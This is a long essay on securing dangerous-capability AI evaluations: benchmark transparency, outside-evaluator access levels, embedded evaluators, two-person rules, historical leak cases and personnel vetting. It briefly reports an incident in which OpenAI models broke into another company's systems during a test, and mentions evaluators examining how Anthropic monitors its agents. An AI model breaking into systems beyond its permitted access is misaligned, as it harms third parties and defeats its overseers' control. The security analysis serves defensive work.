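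They accepted that hazard explains part of this. A scoring guide for a bioweapons trial could help an attacker, and they called the trade-offs difficult. However, developers also left out facts that seem harmless, such as the range of possible scores, whether the testers had tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, and who had done the red-teaming. Hazard is an even weaker explanation for the silence of the other four companies, because a developer can say that it ran a test without revealing its contents.

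Ho and Berg pointed to a less flattering possible reason: developers have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra safety work. Their review can't show how often that happened. Some omissions may come from haste, or from a wish to keep a test out of training data. Ho and Berg suggested placing more trust in outside evaluators, but in two of the outside studies they considered, the evaluators didn't name the models they had tested. Ho and Berg concluded that the published tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but that the tests couldn't rule it out either. They therefore thought Anthropic had largely been right to tighten its safeguards.

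Developers may have changed their reporting since then, and the tests have aged. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues at the research institute RAND, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer give useful information. Some difficult tasks still separate stronger models from weaker ones, and models have recently improved most on the hard tasks that may bear on real-world risks. Harder tasks tend to be more hazardous, which is a reason to let fewer people into the compartment, but they also need better experts to write and check them.

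Even in this field, researchers can publish the number of participants, the comparison group and the measure of success without giving instructions for a hazardous procedure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled a sensitive virology procedure. The researchers registered their plan in advance and reported that 5.2 per cent of people with a language model completed the whole sequence, against 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference well within chance. That result may not hold for today's models, which are much stronger.

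DualChem is more transparent than the opaque tests in Epoch's review. Scale AI, a data and testing company, built it with CAISSI, the US government's AI evaluation centre, and announced it in October 2026. Government experts helped decide its scope and how to classify the questions. Sehwag describes 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and purification, which chemists wrote and PhD-level reviewers checked. Scale tested more than 30 models on them. The average model scored about 50 per cent and the best about 67 per cent. People with chemistry degrees improved from about 32 to 48 per cent with a model's help.

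Scale made all of that public but kept the test data private. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the company's head of policy, Max Fenkell, explains that models learn widely distributed tests, so Scale withheld the data to keep the results trustworthy. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also publishes every result but keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. Both firms gave accurate measurement as their reason for secrecy, rather than the danger of the questions.

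Readers of Scale's announcement can ask sensible questions about the scores, which was hard to do with the Opus 4 trial, but they can't check whether a DualChem answer is right because the data is private. Scale could describe the subject areas at little risk because DualChem deals with ambiguous requests that often have legitimate uses. For a test that follows one route to a weapon, a list of subjects may reveal the steps.

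### Letting outside evaluators in

Outside evaluators can catch some of these mistakes, but the developer must first give them access to something sensitive. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) mapped the risks of giving that access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Hurel and Glantz are researchers at RUSI, a British defence think tank, and Cuthbert heads cyber security research at the bank Santander. With Google's support, they consulted 39 experts, mainly through three online workshops in late 2025. They left out access by government regulators and looked only at closed models, whose inner workings the developer keeps private.

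Their framework is a grid with types of access down the side and risks along the top. The summary counts six types of access, but the grid itself has eight rows:

- asking the model questions
- reading its internal workings
- changing its internal workings
- its settings
- its training data
- evaluation data and results
- the tools connected to it
- the computers that run it

The seven risks are theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. Another column covers weaponisation, meaning use of the model to cause real harm. The cells are rated low, medium or high, and a high rating means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access.

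Hurel and colleagues give evaluation data a high rating only for accidental exposure, and a low one for weaponisation. They were mainly asking how an outsider's access might endanger the model, for example if an attacker learned from test results where its safeguards were weak. They weren't rating the hazard of the test items themselves, so a team that applied the low rating to the answer key for a bioweapons test would protect it far too lightly. Their ratings are indicative, they say, because they rest on expert judgement as well as published research and incidents. They want evidence from real evaluations to refine the ratings.

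Hurel and colleagues' list of controls is more directly useful. Its principles include need-to-know, giving users only the permissions they need and setting an end date for access. In practice, that means logins that expire automatically, security screening for evaluators' staff and rules on how evaluators store transcripts. Evaluators would also have to tell the developer about a dangerous capability within an agreed number of hours. Hurel and colleagues want these controls to make wider access possible. They argue that developers now restrict access for fear of a breach and that evaluators lack the information they need.

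In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues had already looked at the damage from too little access. Their taxonomy separates access to the model, information about it and the time available for testing. It combines model access and information into three levels, which Hurel and colleagues later adopted.

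| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and replies only | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Some internal data, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A release with much greater capabilities |
| AL3 | Full access to the internal workings | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

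The main danger is a false negative, where a model has a dangerous capability and the evaluators miss it. Evaluators who can use only the commercial version of a model may run into filters that hide what it can do, and limits on the number of questions may leave them with too few results. Lack of time has the same effect, because they can't fix a faulty test and rerun it. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. More access can also help evaluators correct false alarms, since they can repeat a test that gave a surprising result before reporting it.

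The taxonomy helps a developer and an evaluator agree on what the evaluator may do with the model, but not on whether either may see the other's test items. An outside firm could have AL3 access and still be unable to check the developer's answer keys.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with access close to that of an employee doing similar work. Two trials had already taken place. In March 2026 one person from METR, an independent evaluation group, spent three weeks at Anthropic testing how the company monitors its AI agents. In July and August METR and another group, Redwood Research, investigated an incident at OpenAI, whose models had broken into another company's systems during a test. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators.

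The OpenAI investigation shows some of the benefits and limits. When the evaluators found gaps in the first set of transcripts, they asked for a fuller one, and OpenAI agreed to further visits that extended the work from two days to six. But even on site, they had less access than employees, and couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site can give evaluators deeper access with better security. Remote evaluators usually need credentials that work over the internet, which an intruder in their network may steal. On site, the developer can provide the laptop, escort the visitor, lock the review room and check whatever leaves it. However, visitors may overhear unrelated secrets, and staff must spend time on vetting and supervision. Few groups can do this work, and they would have to take people off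 other evaluations.

Charnock and colleagues would also have the developer grant evaluators' requests for further information unless it can give a specific reason to refuse, whereas under need-to-know the person asking has to justify the request. Their rule seems right for records of how a test works. Need-to-know is safer for answer keys, because most questions about a test's quality don't require reading every answer.

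Their paper is about how developers use AI internally, but the arrangement could work well for checking hazardous test items. An outside biologist could review answer keys in a locked room on a company laptop, leaving no copy on a contractor's server. She would still remember some of what she read. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor, like the one-year restriction on some American bank examiners, but such a wait protects trade secrets rather than answer keys.

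### Oak Ridge, the 9/11 Commission and Manning

*Los Alamos from Below*, a 1975 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman about his work on the atomic bomb, contains one of the best-known stories against compartments. Workers at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee were producing uranium for the bomb without knowing what it was for. A visiting physicist, Emilio Segrè, saw them handling large quantities of uranium in solution. Too much in one place could have reached criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself and gives off deadly radiation.

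The officers in charge knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and believed that the plant would never hold that much. They didn't know that a much smaller amount becomes dangerous in water, which slows neutrons down. Feynman went to Oak Ridge and found unsafe stores. On instructions from Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, he said that the laboratory couldn't take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people working there understood the danger. The officer in charge agreed, Feynman explained the physics, and the engineers redesigned the plant.

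This is good evidence that the people who draw up compartments may not know what a job requires. It is weaker evidence against compartments in general, since the engineers needed an explanation of criticality, not the design of the bomb. It is also one participant's account, told some thirty years later, of an accident that didn't happen. Los Alamos allowed much freer discussion among its scientists, and one of them, Klaus Fuchs, was passing bomb secrets to the Soviet Union.

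Another story from Feynman's talk is closer to evaluation work. A group of young technicians had been running calculations without knowing their purpose, and had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them what they were working on, they finished nine in three months. Feynman credited the explanation, but he had also just taken over the group and they had found better methods, so it's unclear how much each change contributed. Still, telling graders what a test is for takes almost no effort and doesn't require showing them another answer key.

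*The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) made a broader case against need-to-know, objecting that the rule assumes officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It also found that agencies punished people for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. By March 2000 the CIA knew that one future hijacker, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had an American visa and that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. Officials didn't add them to a watchlist until late August 2001. When an FBI criminal investigator then asked to join the search for Mihdhar, colleagues told him that the rules kept him out.

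The commission concluded that everyone involved had misunderstood those rules, which would have let the investigator take part. The case shows the harm done by confusing restrictions as much as by restrictions themselves. It doesn't show that sharing information would have stopped the attacks. A clue about a suspect also isn't much like an answer key, because the clue may be useless until someone else sees it. But the objection about prediction does apply to tests, because a compartment's owner can't know in advance which chemist would notice that a question makes no sense. It therefore helps to let outsiders apply to review samples.

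People who disagree with the commission usually cite Chelsea Manning's disclosures. After 2001 the US government shared more information across agencies, and the State Department put a large collection of diplomatic cables on a secret military network. Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had access to that network, and in 2010 she gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 cables, along with hundreds of thousands of military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan. The State Department then cut the network's access to its cable database.

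Wider access made the leak larger. Manning, an analyst working on Iraq, had no need for most of the diplomatic cables, and an access list organised by region would have kept many of them from her. Compartments wouldn't have protected the reports from Iraq, because her job required them. Manning downloaded files in bulk and carried them out on a rewritable disc. The government could have restricted copying, so the case doesn't show that it should have stopped sharing the cables. A company can likewise let an extra reviewer read answer keys on screen, one at a time, without letting anyone export the set.

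## Two-person rules: what they can and cannot protect

Manning could copy a quarter of a million cables without asking anyone. Under a two-person rule, she would have needed either a colleague in the room or a colleague's approval on the system. These are different controls, although security documents often use the same name for both. Two-person presence means that nobody is alone with whatever is being protected. Dual authorization means that a system carries out a command only after two authorized people, who can be in different cities, approve it.

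### How the two forms work

Nuclear weapons handling is the classic case of two-person presence. When American military technicians work on a warhead, at least two authorized people enter the area together and keep each other in view until both have left. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or forbidden. A loyal guard who can't tell maintenance from sabotage doesn't count. Launching a land-based missile is closer to dual authorization. Two officers must each turn a key, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

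The military also uses two-person rules for cryptographic keys, the secret values used to encrypt and decrypt messages. Traditionally, custodians kept printed keys in a safe with two combination locks, and nobody knew both combinations. In *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, Schneier cites the case of John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer who sold keys to the Soviet Union, as a precedent for tightening such rules after a betrayal.

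A team can split a digital key K between two custodians so that neither part is useful alone. The team generates a random string A, as long as K, and computes B = K ⊕ A, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. One custodian keeps A and the other keeps B. Each string looks random on its own, but A ⊕ B gives back K.

If either custodian is ill, however, nobody can recover the key, so larger teams use a threshold scheme. In a two-of-five scheme, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each of five custodians holds one point on the line. Any two custodians can draw the line and find the key, but one point alone leaves every height possible. To require k custodians, the team replaces the line with a polynomial curve of degree k−1. The scheme is weakest when the custodians combine their shares, because the whole key then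 sits on one machine. Whoever controls that machine can copy the key unless the hardware can use it without releasing it.

For ordinary computer systems, the US standards institute NIST lists dual authorization as control AC-3(2) in its catalogue of security measures. The control, reproduced in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), requires an organisation to enforce dual authorization for whichever "privileged commands and/or other actions" it chooses. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and warns about delay where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. Unlike the nuclear rule, the control does not require each person to be able to recognise a wrong act.

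Suppose Ruth Amsel needs to send 40 virology questions to an outside reviewer. She files a request naming the files, the recipient and the reason. The software freezes the files and computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a character. A second authorised person confirms that the recipient may have the material and that the package contains 40 questions and no answer keys, then signs with a hardware token. The server checks that the signatures come from two different people, that both are still authorised and that the fingerprint matches. If so, it sends the package once and records the transfer. Without the fingerprint, Amsel could get approval for harmless files and then swap in others.

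An administrator who can copy the disk directly, restore a backup or edit the list of approvers can bypass a two-person rule. A team should therefore require dual authorization for those powers first.

### Copying and remembering

A two-person rule can stop someone from exporting, copying, altering or deleting material alone, because each of these acts goes through a door or a machine that can be set to require a second person. It can't stop someone who has read an answer key from remembering it and repeating it to anyone, even if a colleague sat beside them while they read.

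A colleague who reads along could also leak the material, and so could an approver who opens the files. Suppose a compartment has 12 readers, and the company appoints five custodians from outside it who open every file they approve. The compartment then has 17 readers, and at the leak rate assumed earlier, the yearly chance of a leak rises from 5.8 to 8.2 per cent.

The company can avoid this by choosing custodians who already have access, or by showing approvers only the file names, the number of items, the recipient and the purpose. But an approver who can't open the files won't notice that one labelled "summary scores" contains an answer key, unless software scans the contents.

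Preventing copying still matters, because people can remember far less than they could copy. A grader who has read 400 answers might recall a handful in useful detail. This limit on memory protects the test better than it protects the public, since an expert may need to remember only the one step that novices usually get wrong.

### Which operations need a second person

Dual authorization is best suited to exporting an evaluation suite. Exports should be rare, a second person can check a request in minutes, and nobody can reliably get the files back afterwards. The software should count the total sent over several weeks, or someone could move the suite in batches small enough to escape the rule. Dual authorization can't detect someone photographing a screen with a phone. Requiring two people to be present can, but only if people read the material in a supervised room.

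Changing an answer key threatens the measurement more than the public. Someone who altered ten of 200 keys could lower a strong model's score by five percentage points, perhaps enough to bring it below a threshold for extra safeguards. The second person checking such a change needs to understand the science, because a malicious correction and an honest one look identical in a log. A reviewer who already has access to the compartment can do this without the material being shown to anyone new, and will also catch some honest mistakes. The same rule should cover deletions and changes to the scoring software. Delaying deletions by a week gives others time to object.

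Running a model with its safeguards removed is harder to control, because approving a session doesn't determine what the operator will ask. In automated tests, two people can approve a fixed set of prompts, and the system can refuse any others. In expert red-teaming, the prompts can't be approved in advance because the experts choose each question based on the last answer. A second expert could sit in, but would see everything the model produced and take up scarce specialist time. A reasonable compromise is to limit the session's length, require two approvals to open it, and have someone who already grades such transcripts review a random sample of the recording. The review can't stop misuse as it happens, but it may deter it, because the operator can't know which parts a colleague will read.

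Reading a transcript generally shouldn't require a second person each time. Admission to the compartment is the decision that matters, and two people can approve it once. After that, requiring a signature for every file adds work without limiting what the reader learns. An outside reader in a locked room is a partial exception, because an escort can watch for phones and notes without looking at the screen.

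A second person should check a report for hazardous detail before it is released, since publication is permanent. That person needs access to the compartment to recognise what the author has disclosed. But requiring two approvals also gives each approver a veto, and a manager could use it to suppress an embarrassing result while citing security. An approver who refuses should therefore identify the passage and the harm, and the author should be able to appeal to someone outside the product team.

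### Model weights and the SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues have written the most detailed proposal for using two-person rules at AI companies. Their draft, dated March 2026, came from a non-profit task force that worked with security staff from AI companies. It addresses Security Level 5 (SL5), which means protection that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the most capable state attackers.

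The draft focuses mainly on the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It calls for companies to require dual authorization for privileged operations, especially those involving the most capable models or the cryptographic keys that protect them. At least one of the two people approving an operation on weights must come from the most heavily vetted of five staff tiers. The draft also requires two authorized people to be present at all times in its "Red Zones", the hardened areas where computers store or process protected information.

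Thiergart and colleagues justify dual authorization by noting that private companies have limited means of vetting people against sophisticated adversaries. If a company can't be confident that each custodian is trustworthy, it can at least avoid depending on any one of them. This argument is stronger for evaluation work, where many of the people who see test items are contractors hired for a few days.

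The reason for a two-person rule carries over from model weights to evaluation answer keys better than the rule itself does. Weights are well suited to the rule because they are enormous and nobody needs to read them. A thief has to move the file, and the draft also limits how fast data can leave the area holding it. An answer key may fit on a page, and its graders have to read it to do their jobs.

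Dual authorization therefore carries over to exports, administrator access, changes to keys and starting unsafeguarded models. Permanent two-person presence mostly doesn't carry over, because it would require graders to work on site in pairs, whereas B3's graders worked online. A team that insisted on it would probably lose some of its best graders and still couldn't control what the others remembered.

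The standard may eventually cover test material more directly. In a forum post, luiscosio, who describes working on SL5 and its companion system for labelling sensitive assets, lists "eval sets" among the assets to label and says two-person rules would depend on the label.

### The argument over pathogen laboratories

Biologists had already argued about requiring two people to be present. In 2008 the US government identified an army scientist as the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, which had killed five people. Officials then considered barring people from working alone with the most dangerous pathogens.

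The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, held a public consultation in April 2009. Its report, *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), records a "general lack of support" for the two-person rule. Participants whose institutions had tried some version of it said it used a lot of resources, and others thought small laboratories would struggle to find enough people. The report made no formal recommendation on the rule.

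In follow-up guidance in 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advised against a federal mandate for two-person rules and said that each institution should decide after assessing its own risks. Besides the cost, it worried that scientists would hurry to avoid inconveniencing the second person and so have more accidents. It still saw value in pairs for riskier jobs, including inventories, transfers and work with animals, and noted that video monitoring could sometimes substitute for a second person in the room.

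The directors of the major American maximum-containment laboratories had made a similar case in *Potential Impact of a 2-Person Security Rule* (LeDuc, Anderson and colleagues, 2009). They pointed out that two or more people were usually working near each other anyway, but that on evenings and weekends somebody would have to put on protective equipment and go in merely to satisfy the rule. They expected such observers to cause stress and distraction, and preferred cameras. Ippolito, Nisii and colleagues (2009), in *European Perspective of 2-Person Rule for Biosafety Level 4 Laboratories*, agreed that a fixed rule was a mistake but doubted that video did much to ensure proper handling.

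In *Department of Defense Biological Safety and Security Program* (2009), a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought that a second person would very likely notice someone preparing an agent for use as a weapon, because that looks different from normal research. A second person would only modestly deter the theft of a small sample, which a scientist could pocket when the other person turned away. The task force estimated that each procedure could need up to four available staff. It judged neither cameras nor pairs effective as laboratories then used them, but preferred cameras with random checks and longer storage of footage, because a thief can't tell when someone is watching.

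This evidence is expert judgement, some of it from directors who would have had to pay for the two-person rule. None of these reports compared thefts at laboratories with and without the rule. The rule was workable in at least one place. The Scientist's *How to fix biosecurity?* describes a contract research organisation that used it even though one of its two sites had only about 30 staff.

Evaluation teams need not worry about laboratory accidents, although a rushed grader may also make mistakes. The distinction between conspicuous and inconspicuous theft is more useful to them. If someone exports an archive, a second person can see that something unusual is happening, as they could if someone were preparing a weapon. Memorising an answer is more like pocketing a sample, except that even a perfectly attentive observer would see nothing.

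### The NSA after 2013

The US National Security Agency (NSA) adopted a two-person rule for its system administrators after Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator access, took a vast number of its documents. *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (Route Fifty, 2013) reports that the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress in June 2013 that the agency had at least 1,000 system administrators. In remarks quoted by Schneier, Alexander said that an administrator could now access or move key information only with another administrator present. Server rooms were locked and only teams of two could enter, but some 15,000 sites needed changes, which would take time.

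Three years later, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven of the agency's 40 planned reforms. The NSA had fully carried out two and partly carried out two more, including two-person access to data centres. At three of the four sites auditors visited, they found unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment inside the protected rooms. Even if two people had to enter together, either could then reach a machine while the other was busy.

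The NSA had told Congress in June 2015 that 34 of the 40 reforms were complete. The DoD Office of Inspector General concluded that the agency's efforts hadn't fully met the aim of reducing insider risk, because it lacked a detailed strategy for carrying out the reforms and measuring progress. The office also found that the NSA hadn't effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access. Doing so would have left fewer people to supervise.

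The audit measured whether the NSA had installed the controls, not whether they had prevented theft. No public figures show how many thefts the two-person rule stopped, either at the NSA or in the pathogen laboratories. The NSA had a large budget and an urgent reason to act, yet it had only partly implemented the rule after three years. An evaluation team has a better chance of finishing because it has far fewer systems to cover. It should still test the rule by trying to get around it.

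### How many custodians a team needs

A team with exactly two custodians can't export anything when either is on holiday. If each of n custodians is available with probability p (say, 80 per cent), independently of the others, the chance that at least two are available is 1 − (1−p)^n − np(1−p)^(n−1). The second term removes the cases where nobody is available, and the third removes those where only one person is. Both availability rates in the table are assumptions, and the last column assumes 250 working days a year.

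| Custodians | At least two available, at 80% each | At least two available, at 60% each | Working days a year without a pair, at 80% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 36% | 90 |
| 3 | 90% | 65% | 26 |
| 4 | 97% | 82% | 7 |
| 5 | 99% | 91% | 2 |

Four custodians are probably enough for a team that exports material a few times a month and can wait a day. A team that works across time zones may be closer to the 60 per cent column, where even a team with five custodians has no pair available about one day in eleven. The calculation understates the risk of having no pair during holidays, because custodians tend to be away at the same time. It overstates the risk when the requester is also a custodian, since only one other person then has to be available. If one of three custodians makes the request, the chance of finding an approver is 96 per cent.

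Each extra custodian needs training and some understanding of the material, and may end up reading it. This is a minor burden for a team of 60. A specialist firm with six staff might have to make nearly everyone a custodian, in which case it would do better to have its client provide the second approval for exports.

### Collusion, habit and urgent work

Two dishonest custodians can defeat either form of the rule. If each of five custodians has a 0.5 per cent chance of being willing to steal, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are willing is about one in 4,000. That figure is too low, as with leaks, because friendship and shared grievances mean the chances are not independent. An outside recruiter who has won over one custodian also has a reason to look for a second.

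A thief may not need a dishonest partner, however, if a colleague approves requests carelessly. If one custodian in five, on average, approves requests without reading them, a thief in a pool of five who knows colleagues' habits has a 59 per cent chance of finding at least one such approver among the other four. In a pool of three, the chance is 36 per cent. A larger pool keeps work moving but also gives a thief more choice. If the software picks the approver at random, the chance of getting a careless one is 20 per cent whatever the size of the pool. A rejected request should then go to the compartment's owner, so that the thief can't keep resubmitting it until the software picks someone careless.

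Custodians become careless when they see too many harmless requests. The B3 graders each assessed some 200 to 400 answers, so requiring approval for every one would have produced between 3,000 and 6,000 requests in a small pilot. Few custodians would still be reading them by the end. Even nuclear crews let checks lapse. In August 2007, after several crews failed to carry out required inspections, airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. A team can keep approvals meaningful by reserving them for a few operations and occasionally planting a request that should be rejected, to test whether custodians are still checking.

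The second person must also decide independently, which doesn't happen when a custodian lends a colleague her token or a manager tells a junior employee to sign. An AI agent working from the requester's account shouldn't count as the second person, since the requester controls its instructions. With separate tokens, the rule also helps against outsiders, because an intruder who steals one password still can't export the suite.

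In urgent cases, one person should be able to restrict access, but granting it should normally take two. An engineer who finds on a Sunday that answer keys are visible to the whole company should be able to lock the files, cancel accounts or shut down the model alone. As long as nobody can delete the data, a mistaken or malicious shutdown will at worst delay work. Restoring access can wait for a second person. For the rare case where someone must release material at once, perhaps to investigators tracing a leak, the system can let one custodian act while it alerts all the others, and the owner can review the decision the next day. If the team uses that route every time a model launch is running late, custodians will routinely release material alone.

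## How governments and AI companies vet people

A two-person rule depends on choosing custodians who can be trusted. Governments use security clearances to decide whom to trust. An AI company can copy much of the clearance procedure, but not the records and legal powers that governments use to carry it out.

### A US clearance from start to finish

The government decides how sensitive a job is before it investigates the person who will hold it. Under the regulation in eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*, agency heads sort national security positions by the damage their holders could do. Someone in a "noncritical-sensitive" position could cause significant or serious damage, someone in a "critical-sensitive" position exceptionally grave damage, and someone in a "special-sensitive" position inestimable damage. More sensitive positions require deeper investigations.

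According to RAND's guide for applicants, an agency must then sponsor the candidate, whose official duties must require access to classified information. Ruth Amsel, the fictional microbiologist, qualified because of the joint chemical test, as her unclassified virology questions would not have been enough.

The applicant then fills out a long questionnaire, traditionally the SF-86. It covers about ten years of homes, jobs and schools, as well as relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use, arrests and some aspects of mental health. Deliberately lying on it is a federal crime. Suppose Amsel reports that she once spent two years at a laboratory in Shanghai, still writes to a former colleague there every week, and owes $30,000 in overdue medical bills.

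The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most federal background investigations, checks what clearance applicants report about themselves. For a Secret clearance, it relies mainly on police, court and credit records and the government's own files. For a Top Secret clearance, investigators also interview the applicant and people who know the applicant.

An adjudicator weighs the results under Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which took effect in 2017. Its 13 guidelines cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of computers. Each guideline explains why the subject matters, then lists facts that raise or reduce concern. The adjudicator also considers the person as a whole, including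 how serious and recent any misconduct was and whether someone could use it to pressure the applicant. Any remaining doubt counts against the applicant.

Amsel's debts are a concern because people short of money may be tempted to sell secrets. It helps that she couldn't have prevented the illness and has kept to a repayment plan. Her friend in Shanghai is harder to judge. The adjudicator will want to know how close they are, whether he works for the Chinese government and whether anyone could threaten him to influence her. The agency cleared Amsel, but another adjudicator could reasonably have refused her on the same facts.

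SEAD 4 also covers carelessness. Someone who has repeatedly taken protected documents home can lose a clearance even if nobody else saw the documents. A company hiring graders can ask referees whether a candidate has been careless with protected documents, which is more relevant to the work than most of what the other guidelines cover.

Once the agency has found Amsel eligible, she signs a nondisclosure agreement, and the agency decides which papers she needs for the chemical test. The checks continue for as long as she holds the clearance. The government used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and those with Secret clearances every ten. It has largely replaced those reviews with continuous vetting, in which software regularly searches criminal, financial, terrorism and other records for new information. If a search turns up an arrest, an analyst first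 confirms that it concerns the right person. Amsel must also report certain foreign trips and contacts herself.

An agency that intends to refuse or revoke a clearance must normally give its reasons in writing. The person can reply, hire a lawyer and appeal. Employees of Pentagon contractors can also ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. The courts rarely offer a further remedy. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and left the merits of these decisions largely to the executive branch.

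Agencies also make lesser decisions about people who never see classified material. The *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, a federal summary, distinguishes a clearance from two other decisions: whether someone obeys laws and workplace rules, and whether they may use government buildings and computers. A contractor who works only on unclassified tests for a government institute might need only those two decisions.

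### How Britain does it

British government staff and contractors normally start with the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, a check on identity, right to work, recent employment and unspent criminal convictions. Three main levels of national security vetting come above it. The Counter-Terrorist Check is for people who work near public figures or at sensitive sites, or who handle material that terrorists would value. The Security Check, which adds a credit check, allows regular access to Secret material. Developed Vetting allows regular access to Top Secret material, after a long interview and a close review of the applicant's finances. According to the Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security* (2017), officials may also ask about an applicant's partner and family and run checks on them.

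The Counter-Terrorist Check fits people who handle answer keys for weapons-related AI evaluations fairly well, because whether it is required can depend on who would want the material. But a private company can't order one for its own purposes, because a government body has to be involved.

British policy gives employers explicit duties after a worker's first check. The UK government's *IPSA Policy* (2021) is meant to ensure that contractors look after their vetted workers, including those employed further down the supply chain, as closely as the government looks after its own. The Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Personnel Reliability Framework* (2021) sets standards for screening, monitoring and investigating these workers. An evaluation team that hires graders through an agency needs a similar rule, because otherwise the team and the agency may each assume that the other is monitoring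 the graders.

### Reliability programmes

Officials who decide on clearances mainly examine a person's past and who might influence them. Those who run reliability programmes also assess whether the person is fit to do the job now. The US Energy Department's Human Reliability Program covers people with access to nuclear explosives, certain nuclear materials and related facilities. They normally need a Q clearance, the department's highest, to enter the programme.

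Every year, each person's supervisor reviews their conduct, a medical team assesses their physical and mental health, and a security official reviews their file. A manager then uses these reviews to recommend whether to renew the person's certification. The department also requires random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year, a psychological evaluation and a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph. Colleagues must report worrying behaviour. A supervisor who has a safety or security concern can immediately take someone off sensitive duties, but this temporary removal is not in itself a reason to cut their pay.

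Much of this vetting exists because a drunk or exhausted technician could cause a nuclear accident. A grader in the same state might misjudge an answer, which a second grader can correct, so drug tests would do little for an evaluation team. But the rule on temporary removal is worth copying. A grader who is going through a bitter divorce or has received a threat is more likely to tell a manager if the result is two months on other work at full pay.

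Private employers would also struggle to copy the medical checks. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer can require a medical examination of existing staff only if it relates to the job and serves a business necessity. A company would find that hard to show for someone who marks virology answers.

### The five levels in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues have drafted a standard for protecting AI models from the most capable states. They describe its vetting scheme as the closest a private company can feasibly come to a government clearance. The scheme assigns every position a sensitivity level (SenL) based on the position's access to the most capable models and to security-critical infrastructure. The company reviews these levels every year and whenever a job changes.

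| Level | Checks | Monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A "Private SF-86", a long disclosure form based on the government's; repeated every 18 months at SenL-1 | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | A standard nondisclosure agreement and acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same form, with deeper checks | Closer than at SenL-2 | Reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
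| SenL-4 | Adds verified interviews with the person and with referees | Closer again | Acceptance of dual authorization and advance notice of travel |
| SenL-5, for custodians of model weights | As for SenL-4; repeated every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of what the person does on compartmented systems | Special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving |

The draft leaves the full definitions to a separate document. Companies can give people provisional access while vetting continues if other controls make up for the missing checks. Checks get deeper at higher levels, but not much more frequent. Over five years, a custodian would be rescreened four times and someone at SenL-1 three times.

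An evaluation team can't adopt these levels unchanged, because they are based on access to models and infrastructure. A freelance grader who reads hundreds of dangerous answers but never logs in to the model could be placed near the lowest level. The team would have to set separate levels for access to answer keys and transcripts.

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5. They suggest that government involvement might fill the gap, through classified contracts, information sharing or new legal authority. A classified contract would give an agency a reason to sponsor some of a company's staff for clearances. Thiergart and colleagues also have no settled way to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, or to monitor staff in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

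Their doubt makes sense because they have in mind a state operation with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. Such an intelligence service could invent a convincing life history for a recruit, or approach someone who has already passed every check. Answer keys for weapons tests may also attract less capable thieves, such as a small group with no experts of its own. Private vetting is more likely to work against them, though a helpful-only model could also interest a state.

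### The proposal to review foreign contacts

In July 2026, Khawam and Schnabel proposed a simpler scheme in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. They were responding to a dispute in June, when the US Commerce Department briefly required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models.

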